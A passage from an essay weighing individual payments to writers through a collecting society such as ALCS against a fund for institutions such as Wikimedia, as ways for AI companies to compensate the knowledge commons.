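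Individual payments can work for a smaller group. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, announced in *Your distribution questions answered* (2026) that 31,569 members would share £12,427,914 in September. This payment, the smaller of the society's two each year, averages £394 per member and comes mostly from photocopying and from rebroadcasts of television and radio work. The society knows whom to pay because writers join and, for some kinds of work, send in claims.

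According to ALCS's *Articles*, its scheme for magazine and journal articles does not pay for work published under open-access licences. If payments for AI use followed the same rule, people who gave their work to the commons would get nothing for it.

However, paying these people individually could do harm. If Wikipedia edits earned $1 each, some people would make edits just for the money, and they could use AI to make thousands an hour that volunteers would have to clean up.

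The same $500 million is more than twice what the Wikimedia Foundation spends in a year. It could pay 5,000 reporters, editors and software maintainers $100,000 each for a year. Funding their work seems much better for the knowledge commons than making $50 payments, because it produces articles and bug fixes that everyone can use and that would not otherwise exist.

A fund for institutions wouldn't compensate a freelance writer who has lost $300 a month in commissions. Professional writers and artists have a stronger claim to payment in their own names. A collecting society or a residual right could deliver it, because there are far fewer of them and contracts usually show who they are. A fund also needs someone to choose which institutions to support, and institutions that depend on it may become reluctant to criticise AI companies. Khattar and Kostakis's limit on how much of Wikimedia's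 budget one company may provide would reduce that dependence. With a limit of 10 per cent and a budget of $200 million, no company could give more than $20 million a year, so the encyclopedia could survive losing any one of them.
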